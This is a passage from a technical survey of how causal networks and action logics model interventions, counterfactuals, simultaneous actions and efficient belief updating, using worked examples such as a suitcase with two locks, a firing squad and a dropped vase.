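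Pearl answers the frame problem by treating an action as an intervention on one mechanism. The modeller doesn't have to write that forcing a barometer reading leaves the weather unchanged, because the storm is not a descendant of the reading. In a model with 50 facts, there are 50 × 49 = 2,450 pairs of a fact someone might set and another that might respond, and the graph determines which responses are possible. The missing arrows encode the assumptions about what an action leaves unchanged, so omitting an arrow by mistake can make the model wrong about any action upstream of it.

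The same approach applies to the ramification problem. When someone forces lock 1 open, the case may open because it is a descendant of lock 1, but lock 2 is not a descendant, so it cannot snap shut. If someone instead opens the case with a crowbar, the action replaces the spring's table and the locks stay closed. A domain constraint stating that the case is open exactly when both locks are open would either rule this out or imply that the crowbar also opens the locks.

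Intervening on a variable does not always change its descendants. In Makhija's counterexample, B copies A, and Y is true if exactly one of A and B is true. Y depends on A along two paths, but their effects cancel, so Y is false whatever value an intervention gives A.

### Editing mechanisms instead of facts

STRIPS also describes an action by what it brings about, but it edits the list of facts, while Pearl edits a mechanism and then recomputes the facts. So opening the last closed lock leaves the case shut in STRIPS, but in the causal network the spring's table is unchanged, and recomputing with it gives an open case. Similarly, in Darwiche and Goldszmidt's example of firing a gun, the modeller describes only the firing, and the network uses the arrows to work out the bang and what happens to the victim.

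The two approaches also differ when an action keeps something as it is. STRIPS lists no change when someone holds a shut case shut, but in Pearl's account the action disables the spring for as long as the case is held.

Unlike an influence diagram, this approach does not require the modeller to foresee the actions. The extra parent F has the same form for every variable, so the modeller can leave it out of the diagram. Each fact in a network of 50 true-or-false facts can be set to true or false, which gives 100 single interventions. The modeller can use the same network to predict the effects of all of them and of their combinations.

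Pearl often illustrates this with circuits. In one circuit, a gate computes Y = "X or Z", and a second gate computes W = "not Y". If a technician grounds Y, making it false, W becomes true. Anyone can predict this from the diagram, although its designer never thought of grounding Y. Another circuit computes W = "neither X nor Z" first and then Y = "not W". The two circuits satisfy the same logical formulas, but grounding Y in the second has no effect on W.

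### After something has been observed

The truncated product uses the network's original tables, which describe the world before any particular observation. Pearl names this as a limit of the formula. The limit is serious because people often act because of something they have observed. For example, a technician replaces a transistor after measuring a low output, and the probability that the output will rise depends on what the measurement implies about the rest of the circuit.

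His later example is a firing squad. If the court orders an execution, the captain signals and riflemen A and B both shoot. The prisoner dies if either of them shoots. Suppose the order has probability 0.5, and A is nervous with probability 0.1, in which case he shoots even without a signal. Given that the prisoner is dead, the question is whether he would still be dead if A had not shot.

Observing that A did not shoot would mean that there was no signal, so the prisoner would be alive for certain. The truncated product replaces A's mechanism with "does not shoot" and keeps the prior probability of an order, so it gives a probability of death of 0.5. Neither answer uses the death properly. The correct calculation has three steps:

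1. Update the background conditions. The prisoner dies if there was an order (0.5), or if there was none and A was nervous (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). Given the death, the probability of an order is 0.5 / 0.55 ≈ 0.91.
2. Replace A's mechanism.
3. Predict. B still shoots if there was an order, so the prisoner is dead with probability 0.91.

In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) call the three kinds of question seeing, doing and imagining, and prove that answers to one kind almost never determine the answers to the next.

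A *twin network*, which Balke and Pearl introduced in 1994, performs the three steps at once. It contains two copies of the captain, the riflemen and the prisoner, one for what happened and one for what would have happened. Both copies share the background conditions, here the court's order and A's nerves. A program enters the death in the first copy, sets A to "does not shoot" in the second, and computes the probability that the prisoner dies there. The networks for troubleshooting a car used the same method, with copies for before and after the repair.

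### Chance inside a table

The three steps work only if all the chance is in the background conditions. They do not work for a network of ordinary probability tables, although Pearl wrote that they do. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks*, by Galhotra and Halpern, gives a counterexample. Suppose a fair coin lands heads, and we ask how likely heads was to come up, given that it did and that nobody intervened. The answer must be 1, but the procedure gives 0.5 because the coin's chance is inside its table, where the first step cannot update it. Software therefore has to move the chance into the background conditions first. bnlearn, a package for Bayesian networks, splits each node into a noise variable and a deterministic rule before it builds a twin network, according to its documentation page *Interventions and counterfactuals*.

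The tables do not determine how to make this split. Suppose a dropped cup breaks with probability 0.6 if it is unwrapped and 0.2 if it is wrapped, and an unwrapped cup has just broken. The tables fix the share of cups that would break unwrapped and the share that would break wrapped, but the share that would break in both cases could be anything from 0 to 0.2. So the probability that the broken cup would have broken even if wrapped could be anything from 0 to 0.2 / 0.6 ≈ 0.33.

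Galhotra and Halpern get a single answer by assuming that the outcomes for different settings of the parents are independent, which gives 0.2 here. They warn that this assumption fails if some hidden factor, such as a hairline crack in the cup, affects both outcomes.

An older dispute is about whether the four kinds of cup exist. Pearl assumes that hidden variables of this sort can always be found. The statistician Philip Dawid replies that in many cases they correspond to nothing real, and that questions about what would have happened are then meaningless. Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, agrees with Dawid about the variables but thinks, like Pearl, that the questions still have meaning.

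Beckers's argument about the variables is roughly this. Suppose a display shows the result of a die, and a model records only whether the result was a six. If it was not a six, the display shows one of the other five numbers at random. A hidden variable that picked the number would also need a value when the die shows a six, and nothing real corresponds to that value. Beckers still answers the questions by treating the possible outcomes as independent, and proves that his method agrees with Galhotra and Halpern's. The method needs a model that leaves out no relevant cause, which is most realistic for things people have built, such as computer programs.

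Carrying over how chance turned out can also mislead. A later revision of *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (2023) criticises the related account in Beckers's *Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2024). In the revision's example, a coin toss settles whether Switzerland and Luxembourg will fight a suicidal war, and the coin happens to prevent it. A planner who relied on Beckers's notion would conclude that tossing coins is a good way to conduct diplomacy. The objection is fair if the question is what to do next, since the next toss may land differently, but it has less force if the question is what would have happened on this occasion.

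For each source of chance, a modeller has to decide whether its variable keeps its value at the next attempt or is drawn again. The variable for a crack in a cup or a broken starter motor should keep its value, because the fault will still be there, while the variable for a coin toss should be drawn again.

### Actions that undo their own preconditions

Many actions work only under some condition. Pearl represents such an action with a replacement table that depends on the condition. If the condition is met, the action fixes the variable, and otherwise the old table applies. Darwiche and Goldszmidt treat firing a gun this way, since someone can fire it only while holding it.

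An action that destroys the condition it depends on is harder to model. A robot can drop an object only if it is holding the object, and after the drop it no longer is. With a single variable for "holding", the action's effect on holding would depend on holding, so the variable would be its own parent. Pearl avoids this by indexing the variables by time, as a two-step network does, with one copy of "holding" before the drop and another after it.

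Indexing by time also determines how long an intervention lasts. In a network without time, a forced variable stays forced. Makhija proves that a later assignment to the same variable replaces an earlier one, but no assignment brings the old mechanism back. In a two-step network, forcing the barometer replaces its table for one step, and the reading depends on the weather again when the person lets go.

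A model without time can still correctly predict where a process ends up. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (Beretta, 2026) derives such models from linear processes that settle down in the long run, so that an intervention in the static model matches a lasting intervention in the process. Suppose a room loses half of its warmth above the outdoor temperature every hour, and a heater adds 4 degrees an hour. The room is 4 degrees warmer than outdoors after one hour, then 6, then 7, and approaches 8. The static model contains only the 8, so it can't predict how warm the room will be after one hour.

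In *Causality and Counterfactuals in the Situation Calculus*, Hopkins and Pearl concede that causal models of this kind have limited expressive power, and embed them in Reiter's notation for describing changing situations.

### Variables without a mechanism of their own

Naming an action by its result works only if each variable has exactly one mechanism, since otherwise it is unclear which one the action overrules. Pearl admits that an arbitrary set of equations need not meet this requirement, and his example is a voltage divider, two resistors in series across a source. Take a 10-volt source and two resistors of 100 ohms, with 5 volts across each. "Set the voltage across the first resistor to 8 volts" could mean any of these actions:

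| Action | Voltage across the second resistor | Current |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the first resistor with one of 400 ohms | 2 volts | 0.02 amperes |
| Replace the second resistor with one of 25 ohms | 2 volts | 0.08 amperes |
| Raise the source to 16 volts | 8 volts | 0.08 amperes |

The modeller can name the mechanism instead, for example by treating the resistances as variables and intervening on them. Pearl thinks ordinary language seldom needs this. People understand "clean your face" or "raise taxes" without being told which mechanism to change, and he takes this as a sign that we mostly divide the world into variables so that each has its own mechanism.

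Physical laws raise a similar problem. When a gas in a sealed box is heated, its pressure rises in proportion to its temperature. *Beyond Structural Causal Models* (2018) points out that a causal model would need this law twice, as the mechanism for pressure and as the mechanism for temperature. The paper proposes writing the law once, as a constraint, with a list of the interventions under which it holds.

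Definitions are the most common case. Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, consider a model with variables for two kinds of cholesterol and their total. A standard causal model permits an intervention that sets the two kinds to 120 and 70 and the total to 180, even though 120 and 70 add up to 190. They keep the sum as a constraint outside the mechanisms and add an operation that *disconnects* a variable from its mechanism.

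Their simplest example represents the temperature with two variables, one in Celsius and one in Fahrenheit. The weather fixes the Celsius value at 35 degrees, which is 95 degrees Fahrenheit, and patients suffer heatstroke from 40 degrees Celsius. If someone sets the Fahrenheit value to 104, no state is possible, because the weather still fixes the Celsius value at 35 while the conversion formula requires 40. Once the Celsius variable is disconnected from the weather, the conversion formula sets it to 40, and the patient suffers heatstroke.

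Some interventions are still ambiguous. Lowering total cholesterol may mean lowering the harmful kind or the beneficial kind. If lock 1 is closed and lock 2 is open, "make the locks match" could mean opening lock 1 or closing lock 2, and only opening lock 1 opens the suitcase. It is safer to define facts like total cholesterol or whether the locks match in terms of more basic facts, and to intervene only on the basic ones.

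### Do the other mechanisms stay the same?

Pearl's account depends on the assumption, called *modularity*, that an action can change one mechanism without disturbing the rest. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) describes this assumption as foundational because the rules for calculating with do(x) fail without it.

Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that do-notation is unnecessary. In their example, people with worse headaches take more aspirin, so the records can show longer headaches at higher doses even though aspirin helps. To find the effect of assigning a dose, they write one joint distribution over the people in the records and a second group who receive assigned doses. They assume that the second group has the same range of headaches, that its doses do not depend on severity, and that aspirin acts on both groups in the same way. The effect then follows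 by ordinary probability. Pearl's construction with F is also ordinary conditioning, so the disagreement is largely about notation. In either notation, the prediction depends on assuming that the other mechanisms stay the same.

This assumption can fail, and Beretta notes that many of the assumptions behind causal reasoning cannot be tested directly. If a suitcase had a security bolt that slid across lock 2 whenever someone forced lock 1, the original network would wrongly predict that lock 2 was unaffected. Adding an arrow would correct the network, but the modeller has to know about the bolt. *Classical and Quantum Causal Interventions* (2018) examines whether mechanical systems ever permit a change to one mechanism alone, and requires an intervention to be an operation that the laws of physics allow.

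*Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026) proves that a real action has the effect of do(x) if the person or program acting chooses it independently of the variable's normal causes and disturbances. The paper applies this to AI agents that use tools. Writing to a database can satisfy the condition, but rephrasing a prompt to the same language model that the agent is reasoning about does not.

People break the condition too. Suppose storms come on 20% of all days and 50% of dark days, and a prankster forces the barometer down only on dark days. A storm will then follow 50% of the forced readings, although the needle has no influence on the weather. Pearl handles such policies by predicting separately for dark and bright days. On dark days the probability of a storm is then 0.5 with or without the prankster.

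## Combining actions performed at the same time

In Pearl's concurrent-action problem, a modeller has correct tables for turning lock 1 and lock 2 of the suitcase separately, but may not know what happens when two people turn both locks at once.

Suppose both locks are closed. Each table keeps the other lock closed, because its persistence entries assume that nobody else does anything during the step, so neither table gives the case any chance of opening. Four suitcases can share these two tables and still behave differently when people turn both locks:

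| How the locks fail | Each lock opens if turned alone | Case opens if both are turned |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.9 | 0.81 |
| Always together, because one jam holds both | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Never together | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A bolt blocks both whenever both turn | 0.9 | 0 |

Turning one lock and then the other reveals a jam that lasts from one turn to the next, but it does not reveal the bolt.

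Writing a separate table for every combination would avoid the guesswork, but 20 yes-or-no actions have 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. Describing only the 190 pairs would be feasible, but it would leave out interactions among three or more actions, such as opening a suitcase that stays shut unless all three of its locks are turned at once. A usable model therefore has to assume that most actions do not interact, and state how the others do.

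### Separate facts, shared effects and conflicts

Actions that affect separate facts are easy to combine. If one person paints a block while another closes a door, the block is painted and the door is closed. If painting succeeds with probability 0.9 and closing with probability 0.8, and the failures are independent, both succeed with probability 0.72.

Two actions can also cause the same effect. Suppose a traveller sets two alarm clocks, each of which alone would wake him with probability 0.7. He sleeps on only if both fail. If the failures are independent, that has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so he wakes with probability 0.91. This rule is called *noisy-or*. It requires one probability per cause, so ten for ten alarm clocks, whereas an ordinary table would have 1,024 rows.

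Noisy-or gives the wrong answer if the failures have a common source. If the clocks fail only on the 30% of nights when the traveller wears earplugs, the second clock adds nothing, and he wakes with probability 0.7. Noisy-or is also wrong if the probability for each action includes the effect of a cause that is present anyway. Suppose the traveller would wake in time on his own with probability 0.2, and the 0.7 comes from nights with one clock. A clock then fails to wake him with probability 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 when he would otherwise oversleep. With two clocks he wakes with probability 1 − 0.8 × 0.375² ≈ 0.89. Noisy-or gives 0.91 because it counts his chance of waking on his own twice.

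No setting of these numbers lets two actions achieve together what neither achieves alone, since two probabilities of 0 combine to 0. Noisy-or also cannot make one action prevent the effect of another. Both happen with the soup bowl of Gelfond, Lifschitz and Rabinov (1991), in *What Are the Limitations of the Situation Calculus?* Lifting one side of a full bowl spills the soup, while lifting both sides raises the bowl and spills nothing. Suppose each hand succeeds in lifting its side with probability 0.95. One hand alone then spills the soup with probability 0.95. With two hands, the soup spills only if exactly one of them succeeds:

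| How the hands fail | Bowl rises level | Soup spills | Bowl stays on the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.9025 | 0.095 | 0.0025 |
| Always together | 0.95 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Never together | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |

Noisy-or gives a spill probability of 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, about ten times too high even in the worst of these cases. A two-step network gets the right answer if it has a fact for each side of the bowl. Each hand changes its own side, and whether the soup spills depends on both sides through same-time arrows. The modeller does not have to describe two-handed lifting because the table for the soup already covers it.

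Some pairs of actions cannot both succeed. If one person paints a chair blue while another paints it yellow, the description of each action alone gives the chair a definite colour, and no state satisfies both descriptions. The chair may end up blue, yellow, green or striped, and the separate descriptions do not determine which.

Other combinations are impossible. A robot that is standing still can start moving left, and it can start moving right, but it can't do both at once. *Time, Concurrency, and Processes*, a textbook chapter on the situation calculus, calls this the precondition interaction problem, because the preconditions of each action hold but the actions still can't be combined. A modeller can often deal with it by listing the resources that each action needs for itself, such as the robot's wheels or its only arm, and excluding any combination in which two actions need the same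 resource. For 20 actions, the modeller then writes 20 lists instead of statements about 190 pairs.

### Taking the actions in some order

The simplest way to handle simultaneous actions in the basic situation calculus is *interleaving*, which treats them as happening one after another in an unspecified order. The textbook chapter recommends interleaving wherever it works, which is surprisingly often. One of its examples is a door with a spring handle that someone must hold down while pushing. The modeller splits each activity into a start and an end. Turning the handle unlocks the door until someone releases the handle, and starting to push makes "pushing" true until the push ends. The door opens when either activity starts while the other is going on.

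According to the chapter, people usually consider interleaving appropriate if the order of the actions doesn't affect the outcome. This condition isn't sufficient, because lifting the two sides of the soup bowl one after the other spills the soup in either order.

The chapter's own example of a failure is a duel. Only a living person can shoot, so if the shots come in some order and the first one kills, the other duellist never fires. With interleaving, a duel can't have two deaths. The remedy is to let each step contain a *set* of actions, and to rewrite Reiter's successor state axioms so that they ask whether an action is in the set c:

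dead(x, do(c, s)) ↔ (a shot at x is in c) ∨ dead(x, s)

If both shots are in c, both duellists are dead afterwards. Now suppose each shot kills with probability 0.6, independently of the other. When the shots are simultaneous, each duellist dies with probability 0.6, and both die with probability 0.36. If the shots are instead interleaved in a random order, each duellist dies with probability 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.42, and both die with probability 0.

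### Effects that carry over to combinations

Lin and Shoham (1992), in *Concurrent Actions in the Situation Calculus*, pointed out that allowing sets of actions brings back the frame problem in a new form. An axiom that painting a block makes it blue implies nothing about painting the block *and* closing the door, because this is a different set of actions. The modeller needs an *inheritance axiom* stating that the combination also has this effect. With 20 actions, each action belongs to 524,287 larger combinations. Even if every action has a single effect that always carries over, the modeller needs more than ten million inheritance axioms.

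Lin and Shoham call this the action-oriented frame problem, since an action has the same effects alongside most other actions, just as most facts stay true after an action. Their solution is also a default, under which an action has its usual effects in every combination unless a rule cancels them.

Lin and Shoham illustrate their approach with Kautz's stolen car. A thief can steal the car only while the owner is away, and the theft fails if the owner returns at the same moment. A single rule, that a return cancels a theft, applies to every combination of actions that includes a return. For this example, they show that the default version has the same consequences as a full list of frame and inheritance axioms.

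Cancellations can have exceptions. If somebody murders the owner during the return, the theft should succeed. A rule that a return cancels a theft unless something cancels the return would cover this, but the simplest form of the default then has two equally good solutions, one of which cancels the return for no reason. The Yale shooting problem has the same kind of tie. Lin and Shoham suggest a rule that names the exception, so that a return cancels a theft if no murder is taking place, and accept that it is less general.

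*Representing Concurrent Actions in Extended Logic Programming* (Baral and Gelfond, 1993) handles exceptions by letting a law about a larger set of actions override a law about a smaller one. *Explicit and Implicit Indeterminism* (Bornscheuer and Thielscher, 1997) illustrates this with an electrically locked door. Running into the closed door hurts the runner, but if somebody presses the opener at the same time, the door opens and the runner is unharmed. Pressing the opener also wakes a dog sleeping by the door. The modeller writes laws for each action and for the two together. When both happen, the more specific law about injury replaces the general one, but the dog still wakes because no law about the combination contradicts that. The modeller therefore only has to describe combinations whose effects differ from those of the separate actions.

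Thielscher, in *The Concurrent, Continuous Fluent Calculus*, computes the joint effect by going through the actions one at a time. The state after a set of actions is the state after all but one of them, with the remaining action's changes applied. Twenty simultaneous actions therefore take 20 updates, and facts that no action touches pass through all of them unchanged. The conditions for each effect refer to the state before any of the updates, so this is not the same as interleaving the actions.

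His example is a cook who wants to boil an egg for exactly 15 minutes and has two sandglasses, one for 7 minutes and one for 11. The cook turns both and starts boiling the egg at minute 0, then turns the small glass when it runs out at minute 7. When the large glass runs out at minute 11, the small one has run for 4 minutes, so turning it again measures the last 4. At minute 7, two simultaneous events have opposite effects on the small glass, since running out leaves it idle and turning it sets it going. A rule for this one interaction makes turning a glass cancel the usual effect of its running out. The other simultaneous events in the plan, such as turning both glasses at the start, need no special rule.

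The action logic TAL-C describes an action by the *influences* it exerts, such as an upward pull on one side of the soup bowl. Separate laws state how these influences affect the facts, alone or together. The law for the soup covers pulls by two people, by one person with two hands, or by a machine. Actions in TAL-C also take time, so they can partly overlap, as when the right hand starts lifting half a second after the left.

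### When the effects contradict each other

A cancellation rule helps only if the modeller has thought of the conflict. The logics differ on what follows from an unforeseen one, for example when one person opens a door while another closes it:

| Approach | Result of opening and closing at once |
|---|---|
| Gelfond and colleagues | The door is as it would be after one of the two orders |
| Lin and Shoham | The axioms contradict each other until the modeller adds a cancellation |
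| Baral and Gelfond | The combination has no resulting state |
| Bornscheuer and Thielscher | The door may be open or closed, and all undisputed effects occur |

With Lin and Shoham's axioms, the modeller can specify that closing always takes precedence, or that the two actions cancel and the door stays as it was. But a conflict the modeller has not foreseen does not always make the axioms inconsistent. If opening the door requires a key, the axioms remain consistent but falsely imply that nobody who opens and closes the door at the same time can have the key. Lin and Shoham therefore test for conflicts in every state that the domain allows, as well as for overall consistency.

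Interleaving fits opening and closing reasonably well, since a door tends to end up either open or closed when two people pull at it. It fits the chair badly, because neither order of painting produces green.

The disagreement between the last two approaches in the table depends on what the name of an action stands for. If "open the door" means doing something that results in an open door, then nobody can open and close the door at once, and the combination correctly has no result. Bornscheuer and Thielscher take action names to stand for concrete things people do, which may fail. Two people can push at the same door from opposite sides. A contradiction between the predicted effects then shows only that some description is incomplete, and there is no reason to give up the undisputed predictions.

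In their example, one person presses the opener, another runs into the door and a third pulls it shut. Whether the door ends up open is uncertain. The dog is awake, though Baral and Gelfond's rule does not imply this. The rule also gives no result for a light that an agent in Germany switches off while three people in China struggle with this door.

Bornscheuer and Thielscher's reading suits a probabilistic model better, because a transition table needs a distribution for everything agents might attempt. But their method yields only a set of possible states. If "blue" and "yellow" are separate facts about the chair, and each painter's action makes one true and the other false, both facts are in dispute. All four combinations are possible, including a chair that is neither colour, and the modeller still has to find their probabilities.

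### Several actions in one network

A two-step network can represent simultaneous actions with occurrence variables, provided that more than one of them can be true at a time. In the suitcase example, one variable represents turning lock 1 and another represents turning lock 2. Each is a parent of the variable for its own lock, and whether the case is open depends on both locks after the step. If both turns occur, the network gives a probability of 0.81 that the case opens, without a separate description of the joint action.

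The network gives 0.81 because it treats the two failures as independent. To represent the shared jam, the modeller gives both locks a common parent, as with the glasses on the dropped tray, and the answer becomes 0.9. To represent the bolt, the modeller makes each turn a parent of the other lock as well. All three networks give the same predictions for single turns.

Eiter and Lukasiewicz allow the same choices in PC+, where each action is a variable and several can be true together. Their robot example forbids any two actions at once, but a modeller who omits this restriction can write laws that apply only to a combination of actions. For the suitcase, one context variable with four values (both locks open, only lock 1, only lock 2, neither) could give the probabilities for turning both locks at once, and the separate variables would apply when only one lock is turned.

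Allowing combined actions adds rows to the tables. If a drop and a repair can coincide, the earlier table for "broken" grows from 48 rows to 64, and the modeller has to decide what happens to an object that one person drops while another is gluing it. In a rule with an "else" branch, this decision is easy to miss because it depends on the order of the branches. The RDDL rule for "broken" checks for dropping before repairing, so only the drop branch applies when both actions occur. Swapping the branches would give the repair priority without changing any prediction for a single action.

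The number of extra rows depends on how many actions affect the same fact. If at most three of the 20 actions affect any one fact, each fact needs at most eight combinations of actions. A model with 50 facts then needs at most 400 combinations, compared with more than a million for all joint actions. If all 20 actions affect one fact, that fact's table alone has more than a million combinations, unless a rule such as noisy-or describes how the causes combine.

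### Replacing several mechanisms at once

Pearl's interventions combine without additional rules if they set different variables. The truncated product omits the table of every variable that someone sets, and the order of the interventions makes no difference. If two people force the locks open, the product omits both lock tables, and the case opens according to the spring's table. If a third person holds the case shut, the product also omits the spring's table, and the result is two open locks and a shut case. In logic, this result would need a cancellation rule. With 50 true-or-false facts, each forced true, forced false or left alone, there are 3⁵⁰, or about 7 × 10²³, combinations of interventions.

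If the interventions are unreliable, as when people turn the locks instead of forcing them, the modeller must also specify how often they succeed together.

Two actions that set the same variable cannot be combined. Pearl's extra parent F has one value at a time, so do(blue) and do(yellow) cannot both apply to the chair's colour. This follows from defining an action by its result, which makes it impossible to open and close a door at once. Such a definition also leaves out actions that contribute to an effect without fixing it, such as setting two alarm clocks, neither of which guarantees that the traveller wakes.

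The remedy is to give each action its own variable. One painter sets "blue paint on the chair", the other sets "yellow paint on the chair", and the colour depends on both through an ordinary mechanism. The sides of the soup bowl and the influences in TAL-C work the same way. The conflict between the actions then becomes a row in the colour's table for a chair with both paints on it. Experiments with one painter can't fill in that row, so the modeller has to know how the paints mix or have both people paint a chair and look at it.

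## Computing predictions without revisiting every fact

A model can state persistence briefly and still be slow to run. The RDDL rule for the glue takes one line, but a program that applies every rule at every step copies the glue's value whenever anyone does anything. In a model with 100,000 facts where each action changes three, nearly all the work would be copying. The inferential frame problem is how to avoid this copying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott called it the *computational* aspect of the frame problem.

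The sleeping dog strategy avoids the copying by overwriting only the entries that change. The work per update then depends on the number of changes, which is three here whether the model has 100 facts or 100,000. However, the program can miss a change. If the robot takes the tea-cup out of the cupboard but ignores the spoon in the cup, the database will still wrongly list the spoon as being in the cupboard. To avoid this, a program has to follow the links from each changed fact to whatever depends on it, as Davidson and Fehling's projection does.

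### Links between untouched facts

A probabilistic description is a distribution over states, and 20 yes-or-no facts have 1,048,576 possible states. One could instead store one probability per fact, which takes 20 numbers, and overwrite only those that the action changes.

Martin and Thielscher's *Integrating Reasoning about Actions and Bayesian Networks* uses a vase to show what goes wrong. The vase is intact, and it is fragile with probability 0.8. A drop breaks a fragile vase with probability 0.9 and never breaks a sturdy one, so after one drop the vase is broken with probability 0.72. The drop does not affect fragility, which keeps its probability of 0.8, but the two facts are now dependent. A broken vase is certainly fragile, while an intact one is fragile with probability 0.08 / 0.28 ≈ 0.29.

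A program that stores only 0.8 and 0.72 loses this link. If someone drops the vase again, it should be broken with probability 0.8 × 0.99 = 0.792, because a sturdy vase survives any number of drops. The program instead calculates 0.72 + 0.28 × 0.8 × 0.9 ≈ 0.92.

### How the links spread

Links also spread to facts that do not influence each other directly. Suppose Anna, Ben and Clara have each independently heard some news with probability 0.5. At each step, Anna tells Ben with probability 0.5 if she knew the news before the step, and Ben tells Clara in the same way. Nobody forgets the news. In the two-step network, Ben's next value depends on Anna's current value and his own, and Clara's depends on Ben's current value and her own.

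Each cell below gives two probabilities, one if the first person knows the news and one if they do not. If the two are equal, the facts are independent.

| Steps | Ben knows, given Anna | Clara knows, given Ben | Clara knows, given Anna |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.75 / 0.5 | 0.70 / 0.5 | 0.625 / 0.625 |
| 2 | 0.875 / 0.5 | 0.82 / 0.5 | 0.75 / 0.69 |
| 3 | 0.94 / 0.5 | 0.89 / 0.5 | 0.84 / 0.72 |

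After one step, neighbours are dependent but Anna and Clara are not, because Ben told Clara only what he knew before Anna spoke to him. From the second step on, every pair is dependent. Anna's own probability stays at 0.5. In a row of twenty people, the first and the last become dependent after 19 steps.

Storing a table for each pair of neighbours would not be enough even after one step. When Ben knows the news, Clara knows it with probability 0.67 if Anna also knows and 0.75 if Anna does not. If Anna does not know, Ben must have known from the start, so he has already had a chance to tell Clara.

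*Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes* (Boyen and Koller 2013, first published in 1998) describes a small network with few connections in which all the variables are dependent by the third time point. Observations speed this up. In the suitcase example, if each lock is independently open with probability 0.5, seeing that the case is shut makes the locks dependent at once, because if lock 1 is open, lock 2 must be closed. Boyen and Koller conclude that all the variables soon become dependent unless the process consists of completely separate parts.

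### Keeping the whole distribution

The simplest method is to store the full distribution and update every entry. This is easy for 20 facts, which take about 8 megabytes, but each added fact doubles the table, so 40 facts take almost 9 terabytes. Exact tables still work for many facts if the facts fall into separate groups. A hundred groups of ten facts need only 102,400 numbers, but an action that links two groups replaces their two tables of 1,024 entries with one of more than a million.

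Martin and Thielscher store the distribution as a Bayesian network. After each action, their program computes a new network over the current facts and discards the old one. This can take exponential time and memory in the worst case, but they report that it is efficient in their applications, where each action affects few facts.

### Working back from the question

Updating the stored description after each action is called *progression*. *Regression* instead rewrites a question about the future as a question about the start, as the successor state axiom did for the broken vase. For example, to find the probability that Clara knows the news after two steps, a program can work back to what each person knew at the start. If Clara knew, she still knows. Otherwise she knows with probability 0.75 if Ben knew, 0.25 if only Anna knew, and 0 if nobody did. The answer is 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.75 + 0.125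 × 0.25 ≈ 0.72. This calculation needs only the three starting probabilities, because the facts were still independent at the start, and it leaves out facts that have no bearing on Clara.

The disadvantage of regression is that the program has to repeat the work for each question, and the work grows with every action. A robot that has been running for a month would have to work back through the whole month to answer any question. Claßen and Liu (2026), in *On the Size Complexity and Decidability of First-Order Progression*, consider progression more practical because a program performs it only once per action.

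Progression may make the description larger. Claßen and Liu study this growth for logical knowledge bases without probabilities. Progression can also require a more powerful logic than the original description used, but earlier work had found three classes of action for which it does not. Claßen and Liu show that for these classes the description grows at most quadratically, and that the growth is linear for *local-effect* actions, which change only the objects they name. They also identify two restricted forms of logic in which the updated description keeps its form, so a program can always decide whether a conclusion follows. But the bounds are for one action, and they contain a factor that can double for every fact the action affects. These factors could multiply over a long sequence of actions.

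### Updating a probabilistic knowledge base

Liu and Belle (2024), in *Progression with Probabilities in the Situation Calculus*, examine which ways of storing probabilities still work after an action. A list of independent facts does not, as the vase example showed. A table with one probability for every combination of facts still works after local-effect actions, even unreliable ones, if the conditions for an effect do not involve "every" or "some" object. The table must also already contain each fact that the action changes or depends on. However, its size grows exponentially with the number of facts.

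Graphical models can be much smaller. Liu and Belle use a graph whose links join dependent facts, with a small table for each group of facts that are all linked to one another. In their example, the facts are whether the heights of blocks A, B and C are even, and the graph links A to B and B to C. Putting a block on the ground always makes its height even. If a robot puts A on the ground, the program deletes the link between A and B and leaves the table for B and C unchanged.

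Putting B on the ground is harder, because A and C depend on each other only through B. The heights of A and C are both even with probability 0.264. If the program just deleted B's links, it would treat A and C as independent and calculate this probability as 0.4 × 0.468 ≈ 0.187. So it has to add a direct link between A and C before it removes B's links. The action does not touch A or C or change their joint probabilities, but the program has to store those probabilities differently.

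Liu and Belle prove that this editing is exact for actions that always succeed and have the same effect in all circumstances, like those of basic STRIPS. The graph then tends to stay small. Actions with conditions can create new dependencies, and noisy actions are harder still to handle. Suppose the robot puts either A or C on the ground, each with probability 0.5. If A's height then turns out to be odd, the robot must have put C down, so C's height is even. The random choice has made the two heights dependent, and simply combining the graphs for the two outcomes misses this. Liu and Belle conclude that graph editing is less promising for noisy actions, for which the full table is the most obvious choice.

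### Separate clusters

Boyen and Koller use an approximation instead. They divide the facts into clusters and store a probability table for each. At every step, the program predicts the next state using all the connections between facts, computes a new table for each cluster, and discards the correlations between clusters.

Each split adds some error, which might be expected to build up. Boyen and Koller prove that it need not, because randomness in the process makes both the true and the approximate distributions forget where they started. The *mixing rate* γ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions from any two starting states. If each split adds an error of at most ε, the expected error never exceeds

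ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ

The error here is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the possible observations. If a fact flips with probability 0.01 per step, its mixing rate is 0.02, so the bound is 50ε. If it flips with probability 0.00001, the bound is 50,000ε, and if it never changes, there is no bound.

The guarantee is therefore weakest for persistent facts, which make up a large part of most models of actions. The vase's fragility never changes, and storing it in a separate cluster from whether the vase is broken causes a lasting error. After five drops, the separate clusters give a probability of 0.998 that the vase is broken, instead of the correct 0.8. A modeller should keep a lasting hidden fact in the same cluster as the facts it affects.

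In tests, the method did much better than the bound suggests. On a network for monitoring freeway traffic, using two clusters of five variables made each step 15 times faster than exact calculation, with an average error of about 0.0007. On a network for a water purification plant, each step was 31 times faster. The error depended heavily on the choice of clusters. Splitting the traffic variables into four clusters that followed the network's structure raised it to 0.015, and using three clusters that ignored the structure raised it to 0.13. Both were 20 times faster than exact calculation, only a little faster than the two larger clusters.

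### Skipping clusters that cannot change

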